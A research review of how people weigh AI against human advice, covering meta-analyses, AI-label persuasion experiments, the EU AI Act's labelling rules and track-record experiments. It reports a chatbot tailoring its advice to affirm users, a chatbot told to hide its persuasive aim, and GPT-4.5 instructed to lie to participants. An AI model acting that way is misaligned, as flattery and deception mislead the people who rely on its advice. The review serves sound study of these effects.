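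The shopkeeper starts out like a participant in the 2019 experiments, with a general idea of what computers are good at. After she sees a formula fail, she is more like a participant in the 2015 experiments. Her first impressions may last longer when the advice is about the election, because no result will show her that the recommendation was wrong.

### What the meta-analyses found

Later researchers compared people with algorithms in hundreds more experiments. A meta-analysis combines such results by converting them to a common unit. The unit used here is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Below, a positive d favours AI and a negative d favours humans. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.50 means the average rating of AI falls at about the 31st percentile of ratings of humans.

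Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans at a task and the task doesn't require attention to individual circumstances. The data fitted this pattern. People had a modest preference for AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and a larger preference for humans otherwise (d = −0.50).

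MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and sorting large datasets. They resist it more in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they feel a human would better recognise what is unusual about them.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits tasks at the median by how capable AI seemed and how personal the task was. Where AI seemed more capable, people preferred it for the less personal tasks (d = 0.20) but preferred humans for the more personal ones (d = −0.36). Where AI seemed less capable, people preferred humans for both, and more strongly for the less personal tasks (d = −0.70, against −0.40). Personalization therefore seems to matter mainly once people think the AI is good enough. How analytical or emotional a task was did not predict appreciation, so the result is more specific than a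 general preference for machines on logical tasks and humans on emotional ones.

As MIT Sloan explains, coders, rather than participants, rated AI's capability and the need for personalization in each context. This makes the theory harder to test than if each participant's own beliefs were compared with their choices. Coders and participants may share a general impression that AI suits some tasks, and the tasks differ in many other ways. Individual results also varied widely. Even for capable AI on less personal tasks, the supplement estimates that 80% of new results should fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so a new study of such tasks could easily find aversion.

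The shopkeeper's spreadsheet fits the description of a task where people prefer AI, but her vote probably doesn't, because good advice about it would have to consider her circumstances and values. Neither of the theory's two dimensions measures goal-based trust, though.

Qin and colleagues also found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. This is consistent with people praising AI more readily than they rely on it, but the attitude and behaviour results mostly come from different experiments with different tasks. Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for software, in countries with low unemployment, and when each participant evaluated either an AI or a human, but not both. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use, which counts against the idea that familiarity with technology removes aversion.

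### Whether aversion is disappearing

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). They argue that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing fast and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

Their evidence for change comes from comparing studies from different periods. *Descriptive Statistics*, the output of their analysis, gives a d of −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. In the later period, aversion had vanished for judgements of competence and performance (0.02) but remained for behaviour (−0.19). People may thus have come to regard AI as competent before they became equally willing to use it. However, the comparison is between different experiments, not the same people over time, so a change in the tasks researchers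 chose could produce some of the trend.

AI did worse than human experts (−0.27) but about as well as non-experts (0.01). Logg and colleagues compared their algorithm with ordinary participants, which helps explain why they found no aversion, but not why participants preferred the algorithm. Aversion was about twice as large when each participant evaluated both a human and an AI as when each saw only one, perhaps because a direct comparison draws attention to what the AI lacks.

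Results also varied with how much control the AI had. The d was −0.28 for extensively autonomous systems, which supplied about four-fifths of the effects, and −0.05 for systems with limited autonomy, too close to zero to count as evidence of aversion. An advisor that leaves the decision to the user is more like a system with limited autonomy, so the overall average may overstate resistance to AI advice. Similarly, in the experiment by Park and colleagues, far more people refused to let chatbots act for them than refused to consult them.

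Zehnle and colleagues report that aversion shrinks as experiments become more realistic, but the evidence for this is mixed. Effects were somewhat closer to zero when participants had money at stake (−0.16, against −0.22 otherwise) and when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14, against −0.23 otherwise), but neither difference was statistically significant. Studies outside the laboratory found slightly more aversion (−0.25) than the others (−0.21).

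The two meta-analyses also disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found by far the strongest aversion to robots (−0.83), although only 13 of their effects involved them, whereas Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for software. Restaurant robots and self-driving cars may differ too much for either average to be informative.

A third meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, also found that the gap is closing, as Zehnle and colleagues did. Li, Lai and Wang (2025) combined 287 effects from 136 studies, representing over 119,000 people, and describe "a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI". They counted both favourable attitudes and decisions to use AI as acceptance. Acceptance depended partly on the AI's capability and role, how human it seemed, and the scope of its expertise. The two meta-analyses probably draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement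 on the trend is weaker evidence than it would be if the experiments were independent.

Researchers have also tried to reduce people's aversion to algorithms. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effects from 32 experiments and found that the interventions worked, with an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. Promising examples include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

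These methods make people more willing to use an algorithm, whether or not it performs well. That helps in the admissions task, where the model was better than the participants. Describing a contested question in more objective terms could also increase reliance, but it would do so by falsely suggesting that the question has a checkable answer.

### Vignettes, old algorithms and anonymous humans

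Many of the experiments in these meta-analyses are vignette studies, in which participants read a short description of a situation and rate how they would feel or what they would do. For example, they might read that a hospital uses AI to diagnose cancer and rate how comfortable they would be with it. They don't receive a diagnosis themselves, and they lose nothing by answering carelessly. In the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, 88% of effects came from studies that gave participants no financial reason to answer truthfully, and 85% did not record behaviour. A single rating also can't show how a person would treat the same advisor after a month of use.

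Many studies also did not tell participants whether the AI performed better or worse than the human. *Descriptive Statistics* records no such information for 62.5% of effects. People who prefer a doctor to an AI of unknown quality may simply think the doctor is more accurate. That isn't aversion in the sense of rejecting advice that is equally good or better. When studies presented the AI as superior, the average d was −0.11, and the data were compatible with no aversion.

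The articles in the analysis by Qin and colleagues date from 2000 to 2022, and the latest in the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues from 2023, so they include almost nothing on the chatbots that people now use for advice. The technology studied was also older than these dates suggest. Participants in the 2015 experiments saw a number and couldn't ask the model to explain it. A chatbot gives reasons, answers objections and can discuss the user's own situation, so it may be wrong to classify it as impersonal, as coders classified earlier systems.

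The label "a human" is equally vague. People might picture a stranger, a specialist or a relative, and they trust these to very different degrees. An anonymous participant in an online study has no history with the person receiving the advice and no reputation to protect. Outside the laboratory, the alternative to a chatbot might be a friend who knows the user well, an accountant, or no advice at all. We can't predict from the average effect for AI against humans how the shopkeeper would choose among these options.

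### Experiments with current language models

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summed up the earlier evidence as showing that use of advice "does not depend on whether advisors are artificial or human". More recent experiments suggest that the result depends on which AI and which human the researchers compare. The 69 forecasters in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* gave advice from an enterprise AI a pooled weight of 0.65, compared with 0.55 each for the personal AI and the human expert. The confidence interval for the human expert ran from 0.37 to 0.71, so the sample was too small to establish a preference for the enterprise AI.

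Some researchers now test the effect of how advice is written separately from the effect of its label. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 participants gave 1,140 ratings of advice written in the style of an AI, an expert or a peer. Some participants saw correct labels, some saw false ones and some saw none. With this design, researchers can distinguish a liking for chatbots' writing style from a liking for chatbots themselves, which they couldn't do if all the advice were correctly labelled. The study still relies on vignettes and ratings.

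The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues avoided several of these weaknesses by using live conversations and a real lottery prize. Donations did not differ significantly, but participants rated the advice of the chatbot, ChatGPT-5.5, as more convincing and of higher quality than human advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations.

The chatbot received those ratings partly because its advice was more detailed. It wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisors. It was also more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations, and it suggested an amount in 64% of conversations, compared with 33% for humans. The human advisors were strangers recruited online, so a knowledgeable friend might have come closer to the chatbot's ratings. Because the two kinds of advisor differed in several ways, the experiment can't isolate the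 effect of knowing that the advisor is an AI. In addition, only 64% of participants with a human advisor believed that they had talked to a human, although the experimenters had promised not to deceive anyone. Limiting the analysis to those who believed it didn't change the result for donations.

Other experiments with real consequences have given different results. Maier and colleagues cite Babin and Chauhan (2026), who found that people in economic games preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it than after AI advice. They also cite Leib and colleagues (2024), who found that advice to be dishonest increased dishonesty whether it came from a human or an AI. These experiments mostly used one-way messages rather than live conversation, and that difference may be important. Jones and colleagues compare human and AI advisors over repeated rounds with feedback.

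In a live conversation, an AI can also change its advice to suit the person asking. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave the whole sum to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested donating about £37 on average. It never openly challenged what participants were doing, and affirmed it in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. An experiment that shows everyone the same text under two labels can't detect this kind of accommodation. A shopkeeper who reveals which party she favours before asking for advice may therefore get a different recommendation from one who doesn't.

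## Experiments that label a message as written by AI

Researchers have used fixed texts to test whether an AI label makes a message less persuasive. Because a fixed text doesn't adapt to its reader as a chatbot does, they can isolate the effect of naming AI as the author.

### The same words under different names

To test whether a label affects persuasion, researchers can ask people to rate their opinion on a scale before and after they read a message. Everyone reads the same message, but the researchers randomly assign each person to see it with an AI label, a human label or no label. The difference between the groups in average opinion change measures the label's effect.

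Comparing an AI label with a human label shows whether readers discount arguments they think came from a machine. The effect of a labelling law is better measured by comparing an AI label with no label, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled. In journalism research, the systematic review *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* found only ten studies of AI disclosure, and few of them separated the effect of the disclosure from that of the stated author.

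Gallegos, Shani and colleagues made both comparisons with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote four messages of about 100 words each, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. The messages argued that geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, is too risky to consider; that importing drugs endangers safety controls and the American drug industry; that colleges should pay their athletes salaries; and that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. The researchers needed messages that would persuade people, since otherwise a label would have no effect to reduce, so they picked issues that people seldom discuss and that don't divide the parties.

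Each participant read one message. The message on athletes, for example, cited $18.9 billion in college sports revenue and a market value of $178,000 a year for an average college football player. One group was told that the text came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another that a human policy expert wrote it, and a third was told nothing about its author. Participants also picked a number from 1 to 10, supposedly to choose among several models or experts, but they got the same text whatever they picked. The averages below come from the preprint by Gallegos and colleagues and are all on scales of 0 to 100.

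| Label | Change in support for the policy | Perceived accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.49 | 43.93 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.75 | 45.66 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.86 | 45.61 |

Across the three groups, support moved towards the message by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no statistically significant difference to persuasion or to either rating.

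Labels would also have no effect if nobody believed them, so the researchers checked whether participants did. In the published version, 92.0% of participants with a label believed it (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one). These figures are generous because they include participants who hadn't wondered about the author until they were asked. Among participants without a label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

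### How large an effect the experiment rules out

"No significant difference" can mean that a label has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect its effect. After adjusting for the policy and for people's first answers, the AI label produced 0.11 points more persuasion than no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The unlabelled message moved people by 9.35 points, so the data are evidence against the label reducing persuasion by more than about a fifth, but they are consistent with a reduction of a tenth.

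The comparison with the human expert is less conclusive. The message was 1.04 points less persuasive with the AI label, with an interval from −2.89 to 0.80, so the AI label could reduce the message's effect by about a quarter compared with the human expert label. When Gallegos and colleagues dropped the 86 people who failed the belief check, the estimated gap grew to 1.82 points, with an interval from −3.74 to 0.10. This isn't a better estimate, because removing people based on how they reacted to a label can make the groups less comparable. But a modest preference for the human expert remains quite possible. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points. Age was the only one of the five characteristics tested that made a clear difference.

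The 9.74 points may also include some change that isn't persuasion. The study had no group without a message, and the second questionnaire reminded people of their first answers, so some may have changed their answers to please the researchers. This would affect all three groups equally, but the real persuasive effect would be smaller than 9.74 points, and a label that reduced it by 1.7 points could remove more than a fifth of it.

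Both labels also described the source as an expert, so the result shows that an "expert AI" persuades about as well as a human expert. A message labeled only as written by AI might persuade less. Neither source had an obvious reason to mislead Americans, unlike *Pravda*. An election is a harder case than athletes' pay, since voters often have party loyalties that would affect how they read the message.

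### When labels lower ratings

In other experiments, AI labels do make people think less of a text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. They drew their sample at random from postal addresses, so it represents the public better than the volunteer panels that most of these experiments use. For half the participants, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it, next to a small "AI" icon.

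The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range, and slightly lowered interest in learning more about the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for basic income (−0.022 on a five-point scale, p = 0.616). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.06.

The label seems to have changed ratings but not persuasion, though the design leaves the effect on persuasion uncertain. Wang and colleagues asked about support only after the reading, and every participant read an article, so the experiment can't show whether the article persuaded anyone. If it didn't, the label had no persuasion to reduce. The label's position at the bottom of the page may also matter, because readers had finished the argument before they learned who had supposedly written it.

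The experiment took place in mid-2024, when many participants had heard little about generative AI. Half the participants first read a short explanation of the technology, and for them the label reduced perceived accuracy less. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI writing seem more normal. If so, the label's effect may have shrunk as chatbots became more familiar.

Ratings fall further when the human alternative is a trusted professional. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) had 1,502 American adults read conversations in which someone asks a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT for health advice. In two of the conversations, one about eggs and cholesterol and the other about chest pain, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's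 at 3.21. They also rated whether the patient should follow the advice on a four-point scale, giving the nurse 3.36, the AI nurse 3.20 and ChatGPT 3.22.

The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Some participants read advice that fitted common sense, such as going to the emergency room with chest pain. Others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating the pain as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Ratings of whether to follow the advice were 0.28 points lower when it was surprising, and 0.16 points lower when it came from the AI nurse rather than the human one.

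In a third conversation, which was closer to a contested question, a woman asks whether to freeze her eggs to have children later. The answer is neutral, stresses her autonomy, or favours starting a family by natural means. The stated source again affected credibility. Participants didn't think the AI sources were less politically biased than the nurse, although the researchers had expected them to. The source mattered no more for slanted answers than for neutral ones.

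Nurses can lose their licence and are accountable to patients, so the gap may reflect respect for nurses more than doubts about AI. Landrum and colleagues also removed anyone who couldn't say who had given the advice, which left a sample unusually attentive to labels. Participants didn't report an opinion before reading, and the decision belonged to a fictional patient, so the experiment measures trust in advice but provides little evidence of how far the advice would move someone who needed it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* similarly found that, for ethical dilemmas, people prefer AI advice less often when they know its source.

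All these labels lowered ratings of content that was accurate or at least reasonable. An experiment in China in spring 2024 tested a label on both true and false content. Its 433 participants rated eight posts about food safety and disease, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated debunked rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice warning that AI had generated them. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and, more worryingly, raised that of false ones.

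The researchers suggest that the notice reminded readers of the idea that machines are objective, which made false claims that sounded factual more believable. A simpler possible explanation is that it merely made readers less sure of their own judgement. That would pull ratings of both true and false posts towards the middle, because the researchers had used a pilot test to choose accurate posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. On either account, readers became worse at telling true posts from false ones, whereas a warning should make them better at it. The study used only eight posts on two health topics, so the finding needs repeating, preferably in other countries.

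### Why a rating can fall while persuasion holds

Rating an article's accuracy is a different task from forming an opinion on its topic. Readers who can't check whether an article is accurate may reasonably treat its author as evidence. But when they decide whether colleges should pay athletes, they can think about the reasons themselves. If people who earn money for an institution deserve a share of it, they deserve it no matter who makes the argument.

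This explanation doesn't cover figures such as the $178,000. Gallegos and colleagues think the labels may have made little difference because the messages were factual and logical, but a message full of facts gives readers more to take on trust. Participants rated the messages' accuracy at about 64 out of 100 under every label. They may have thought an expert AI was as good a source of statistics as a human expert.

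When two labels have equal effects, readers may be ignoring the source, or they may be weighing it carefully and finding the two sources equally credible. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment needs a source that people have reason to distrust.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera was there. Learning that AI made the image removes most of its value as evidence, whereas an argument can be just as good if AI wrote it.

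Some of the gap between ratings and persuasion may also arise because labels that lower ratings reduce persuasion by too little for these experiments to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 10 points of perceived accuracy add 1 point to how far a message moves a reader. The label in the basic-income experiment lowered perceived accuracy by about 4% of the scale, or 4 points in 100, so persuasion would fall by 0.4 points. Gallegos and colleagues recruited about 1,500 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Because halving the difference quadruples the number of people required, the same chance of detecting a 0.4-point difference would take about 84,000.

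A label might also change how closely people read. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants. Telling people at the outset that AI had created a public health message lowered its credibility and reduced the information they retained by 17%. Hovland and Weiss's students, however, learned as much from sources they distrusted as from those they trusted. If people skim messages labeled as AI-written, the label could make a message less effective even if they never consider whether its author is credible.

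Pooled results suggest that the average disadvantage of an AI source is small. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators influenced perceptions, attitudes and behaviour about equally, but AI had less influence on people's stated intentions.

### Labels in conversation

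A chatbot can answer a user's objections, which gives its arguments more chance to work but also gives the user more time to think about who is arguing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to name a conspiracy theory they believed or, failing that, another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. Some participants read that they were talking to an AI, and others to an "expert".

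Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" labels. Making the chatbot's conversation style more human made no difference either. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence lowered people's confidence.

Participants were never told outright that the expert was human, though. In comments at the end, 45% of those in the expert group wrote as if they had talked to a person, and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

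*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a different result with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Participants' confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points when they thought they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a human. The researchers had expected the AI label to help, because people might feel less judged by a machine. The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, not an expert. Participants considered this person more neutral than the AI and less threatening to their freedom.

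The gap depends partly on who remained in the analysis. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, about a third of the human-label group, and had no comparable reason to exclude anyone from the AI group. If the excluded people had shifted by 7 points, like those who knew it was an AI, the human label's advantage would have been about 4 points rather than 5.9. If they hadn't shifted at all, it would have been under 2. The exclusions therefore probably enlarged the effect, but they would account for most of it only if the excluded people had shifted much less than those who knew it was an AI.

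Ballot and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with the earlier study. Health matters more to people personally than an old assassination does, and people may have become warier of chatbots. The second explanation would mean that the earlier null results are out of date, but an experiment from July 2026 on ordinary policy issues found no sign that the negative effect of an AI label had grown.

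That experiment also comes closest to showing what a chatbot label would do in practice. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted with a recent OpenAI model that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. A control group saw no disclosure. A second group saw the European Union's label for AI-generated content before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a specific position, persuade with facts and hide this aim.

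Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group and by 13.1 points with the label. The analysis ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Support rose by only 6.3 points in the third group, whose participants also argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign.

The label gave people almost no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of the control group reported seeing a label, although they had not been shown one. In the terms used for the shopkeeper's chatbot, the label identifies the type of advisor but has no bearing on goal-based trust, whereas the instructions gave people new and direct evidence that the advisor was slanted. A warning that a chatbot is politically biased works in a similar way, and *Perceived political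 bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that such warnings also make the chatbot less persuasive.

This is good evidence that information about a source's motives can change minds about a contested question. It doesn't show which part of the disclosure mattered, because the position, the method and the instruction to conceal all appeared together. Some participants may also have changed their views as much as the others but been reluctant to admit it after reading that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so the effects would probably be smaller for an average issue.

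### Trust in people who admit to using AI

Readers learn something about a message from its AI label, but when a person admits to using AI, others also learn something about that person. Suppose the shopkeeper's accountant tells her that a chatbot drafted the advice on her pension. She might believe the figures as much as before but think less of the accountant, because she thought she was paying for the accountant's judgement.

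Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, studied this second kind of trust across tasks from writing to analysis and art. The people disclosing AI use included supervisors, subordinates and professors. There were 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. People trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The penalty was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that the work no longer seems to have been done in the proper way.

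Trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use. If, hypothetically, disclosure lowered trust by one unit and exposure lowered it by two, silence would reduce trust less on average whenever the chance of exposure was below one half. Where AI writing is hard to detect, a voluntary disclosure rule therefore favours people who keep quiet over those who disclose. The public health experiment in *The disclosure dilemma* found a similar trade-off for institutions. Disclosing AI use at the start hurt the message but preserved the institution's credibility, while a later revelation damaged trust in the source.

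These findings are compatible with those on persuasion. The disclosure may lower the shopkeeper's trust in the accountant, making her less likely to go back next year, without changing her view of the pension advice. An experiment would miss this loss of trust if it measured only opinion change, while measuring only trust in the accountant would wrongly suggest that the advice had lost its influence.

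### What a labelling law can do

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that companies that provide chatbots must now ensure users are told they are dealing with an AI. The Act also requires those who deploy AI-generated or manipulated content to label it, according to *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In the United States, two bills introduced in Congress in 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, would have created similar duties but did not pass. China requires service providers to mark AI-generated content.

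The experiments give little reason to expect that rules requiring AI labels on text or obvious chatbots would do much to protect people from political persuasion. A label may still be worth having because some people don't want to discuss their vote with a machine, however good its arguments, and they can act on that preference only if they know what they are talking to. This right to know doesn't depend on whether the label changes anyone's opinion. It matters most where AI authorship isn't obvious, as with a text in a news feed or a chatbot that passes for a person.

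Wang and colleagues warn that once readers expect AI content to carry a label, they may assume that unlabelled text was written by a person and trust it more than they should. People running covert influence campaigns would benefit from that assumption and have the least reason to label their text. A label also doesn't indicate whether a text is accurate, although the Chinese participants' ratings of the rumours suggest that some readers take it as a sign of quality. General warnings may not correct these mistakes. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues told some of their 508 participants that a chatbot's training data were uncertain, and found no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot or believed what it wrote about sunscreen.

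Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding the chatbot's purpose and instructions to the label. They take the idea from an EU regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsors but doesn't cover chatbots. The proposal is practical for a campaign's chatbot, because someone wrote the instructions and could publish them. The effect of these disclosures depends on honest reporting, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want them to be binding and open to audit. They also expect people to become less attentive to the disclosures as they become routine.

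The shopkeeper's general-purpose chatbot is a harder case because a slant acquired in training wouldn't appear in a published prompt. The chatbot may have no instruction to favour any party, so a truthful disclosure of its instructions could wrongly reassure her.

Experiments that require people to read a message or hold a conversation also can't show how many would otherwise have stopped early. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to complete two rounds of chat, whereas a voter at home can close the window as soon as the label appears. The dropout figures in Boissin and colleagues' experiment give no sign that people avoid AI, since 42.7% of those assigned to the AI left before the end, compared with 47.5% of those assigned to the "expert". But those people had signed up for a paid survey, and a campaign's chatbot would have to keep the attention of people who had not signed up for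 anything.

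## Experiments on an AI advisor's track record

After using a chatbot for a while, people can judge it by its track record, the right and wrong answers they have seen it give, as well as by its label. The shopkeeper, for example, has seen three formulas work. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how such a record affects whether people follow the next piece of advice, and on what happens when nobody confirms which earlier answers were right.

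### Five conversations with an advisor

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. One example is which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. It moves forward, because the heavier air collects at the back. In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, about what they would get by chance.

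The researchers then chose five of the 30 questions for each participant to discuss by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes per question. The advisor was GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer and to lie if that helped. They told participants only that the advisor might not always be correct.

The first four conversations established the advisor's track record. A helpful advisor argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. Each participant had confidently answered two of the four questions correctly and the other two incorrectly. Every advisor agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so people couldn't prefer the helpful advisor merely because it agreed with them more often. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always argued against the participant's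 answer, and the researchers counted how many people changed their answer.

Some participants got feedback, meaning they saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many people switched to the advisor's answer in the last round.

| Experiment | Decision-makers | Advisor | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
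| 2 | 128 students | Chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 420 students in all | Chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | | Chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | 263 adults in all | Chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | | Person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### With and without the correct answers

In the first experiment, people only partly used the feedback. After watching the advisor get four answers wrong in a row, 61% still switched to its fifth answer. The last question was the one each person felt least sure about, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. A good record also made false advice more effective. Among the 24 people whose helpful advisor argued for a wrong answer in the last round, 96% accepted it.

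In the second experiment, nobody saw the correct answers, and the advisor's record made no difference. But people may follow almost anyone on a question they know nothing about, and the researchers ran the two experiments at different times.

The third experiment addressed both problems. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to see the correct answers or not. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The chatbot argued for the wrong answer, so every student who switched gave up a correct belief. With feedback, 67% of students switched when advised by the helpful chatbot and 21% when advised by the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

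The 10-point difference in favour of the unhelpful chatbot could easily be due to chance, since these two groups had only 97 people in total. Even so, by a rough calculation from the percentages, an unconfirmed good record is unlikely to have helped by more than about 10 points, whereas a confirmed one helped by 46.

People without feedback noticed some of the errors. When a chatbot disagreed with them in the first four rounds of the third experiment, they adopted the helpful chatbot's answer 81% of the time, but the unhelpful chatbot's only 48% of the time. They seem to have rejected particular claims without concluding that the advisor was unreliable. In the second experiment, they also rated the helpful advisor as wrong less often than the unhelpful one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but then followed both equally. From the ratings alone, a researcher would have thought that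 people had learned which advisor to rely on.

Even with feedback, people couldn't tell why the advisor was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the unhelpful advisor rated honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely explanations. The advisor's record contained a clue. An advisor that guesses between two answers has only a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong four times in a row, so such a run suggests either that the questions are misleading or that the advisor knows the answer and argues for the other one. The difference between incompetence and deception matters because a user can keep an ignorant advisor for easier questions but has reason to stop consulting a deceptive one altogether.

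### Whether reliance starts high

When people disagreed with the chatbot in the first round of the fourth experiment, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. After four correct answers from a helpful chatbot, they did so 90% of the time, which was not a significant rise. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the chatbot more as it proved itself. They conclude instead that trust in chatbots starts high and that people lose it when they see errors.

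This description fits the first two experiments well. Reliance on the unhelpful advisor was 89% when people didn't see its errors and 61% when they did. Seeing the helpful advisor's successes changed reliance by only 5 points, since people who already accept nearly everything an advisor tells them can't accept much more.

However, a good record seems to have made the chatbot more persuasive when people held confident views. In the third experiment, 67% changed their minds in response to the helpful chatbot when they had seen that its earlier answers were right, compared with 38% when they hadn't. This comparison wasn't planned, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

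The planned comparison in the fourth experiment was also biased against a good record. The helpful chatbot was always right in the first round but only half the time in the last, and people resist false claims somewhat more than true ones. The mixed chatbot's first round is a fairer baseline, because its answer was also assigned at random. From that baseline of 74%, a good record raised reliance to 90% and a mixed record lowered it to 55%. The rise was only borderline significant, so the evidence that people gain trust is weaker than the evidence that they lose it.

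All of this evidence concerns an advisor's track record on one kind of question. Testing whether trust carries over to a different task requires experiments that move people from one task to another.

### Hints and human advisors

A chatbot that talks with someone five times might build a rapport that makes its good record more persuasive. To test this, the third experiment gave some students a one-line hint in place of each conversation. The hint read "The correct answer is", followed by the assigned answer. Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of students, compared with 17% for hints.

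With feedback, a good record raised reliance by 46 percentage points in conversation and by 19 points for hints. Going by these percentages, it multiplied the odds of switching by about eight in conversation and about five for hints. The planned test compared these odds, and the difference was too small to be significant in this sample. A secondary measure, change in confidence, gave borderline evidence of a larger effect in conversation. Overall, the results suggest that people learned how well the source's answers predicted the truth, and that the chatbot's skill in argument had a separate, additional effect.

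In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online. Some were advised by another participant and others by OpenAI's GPT-5. Everyone saw the correct answers. Across all five rounds, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time, and only the chatbot benefited much from a good track record.

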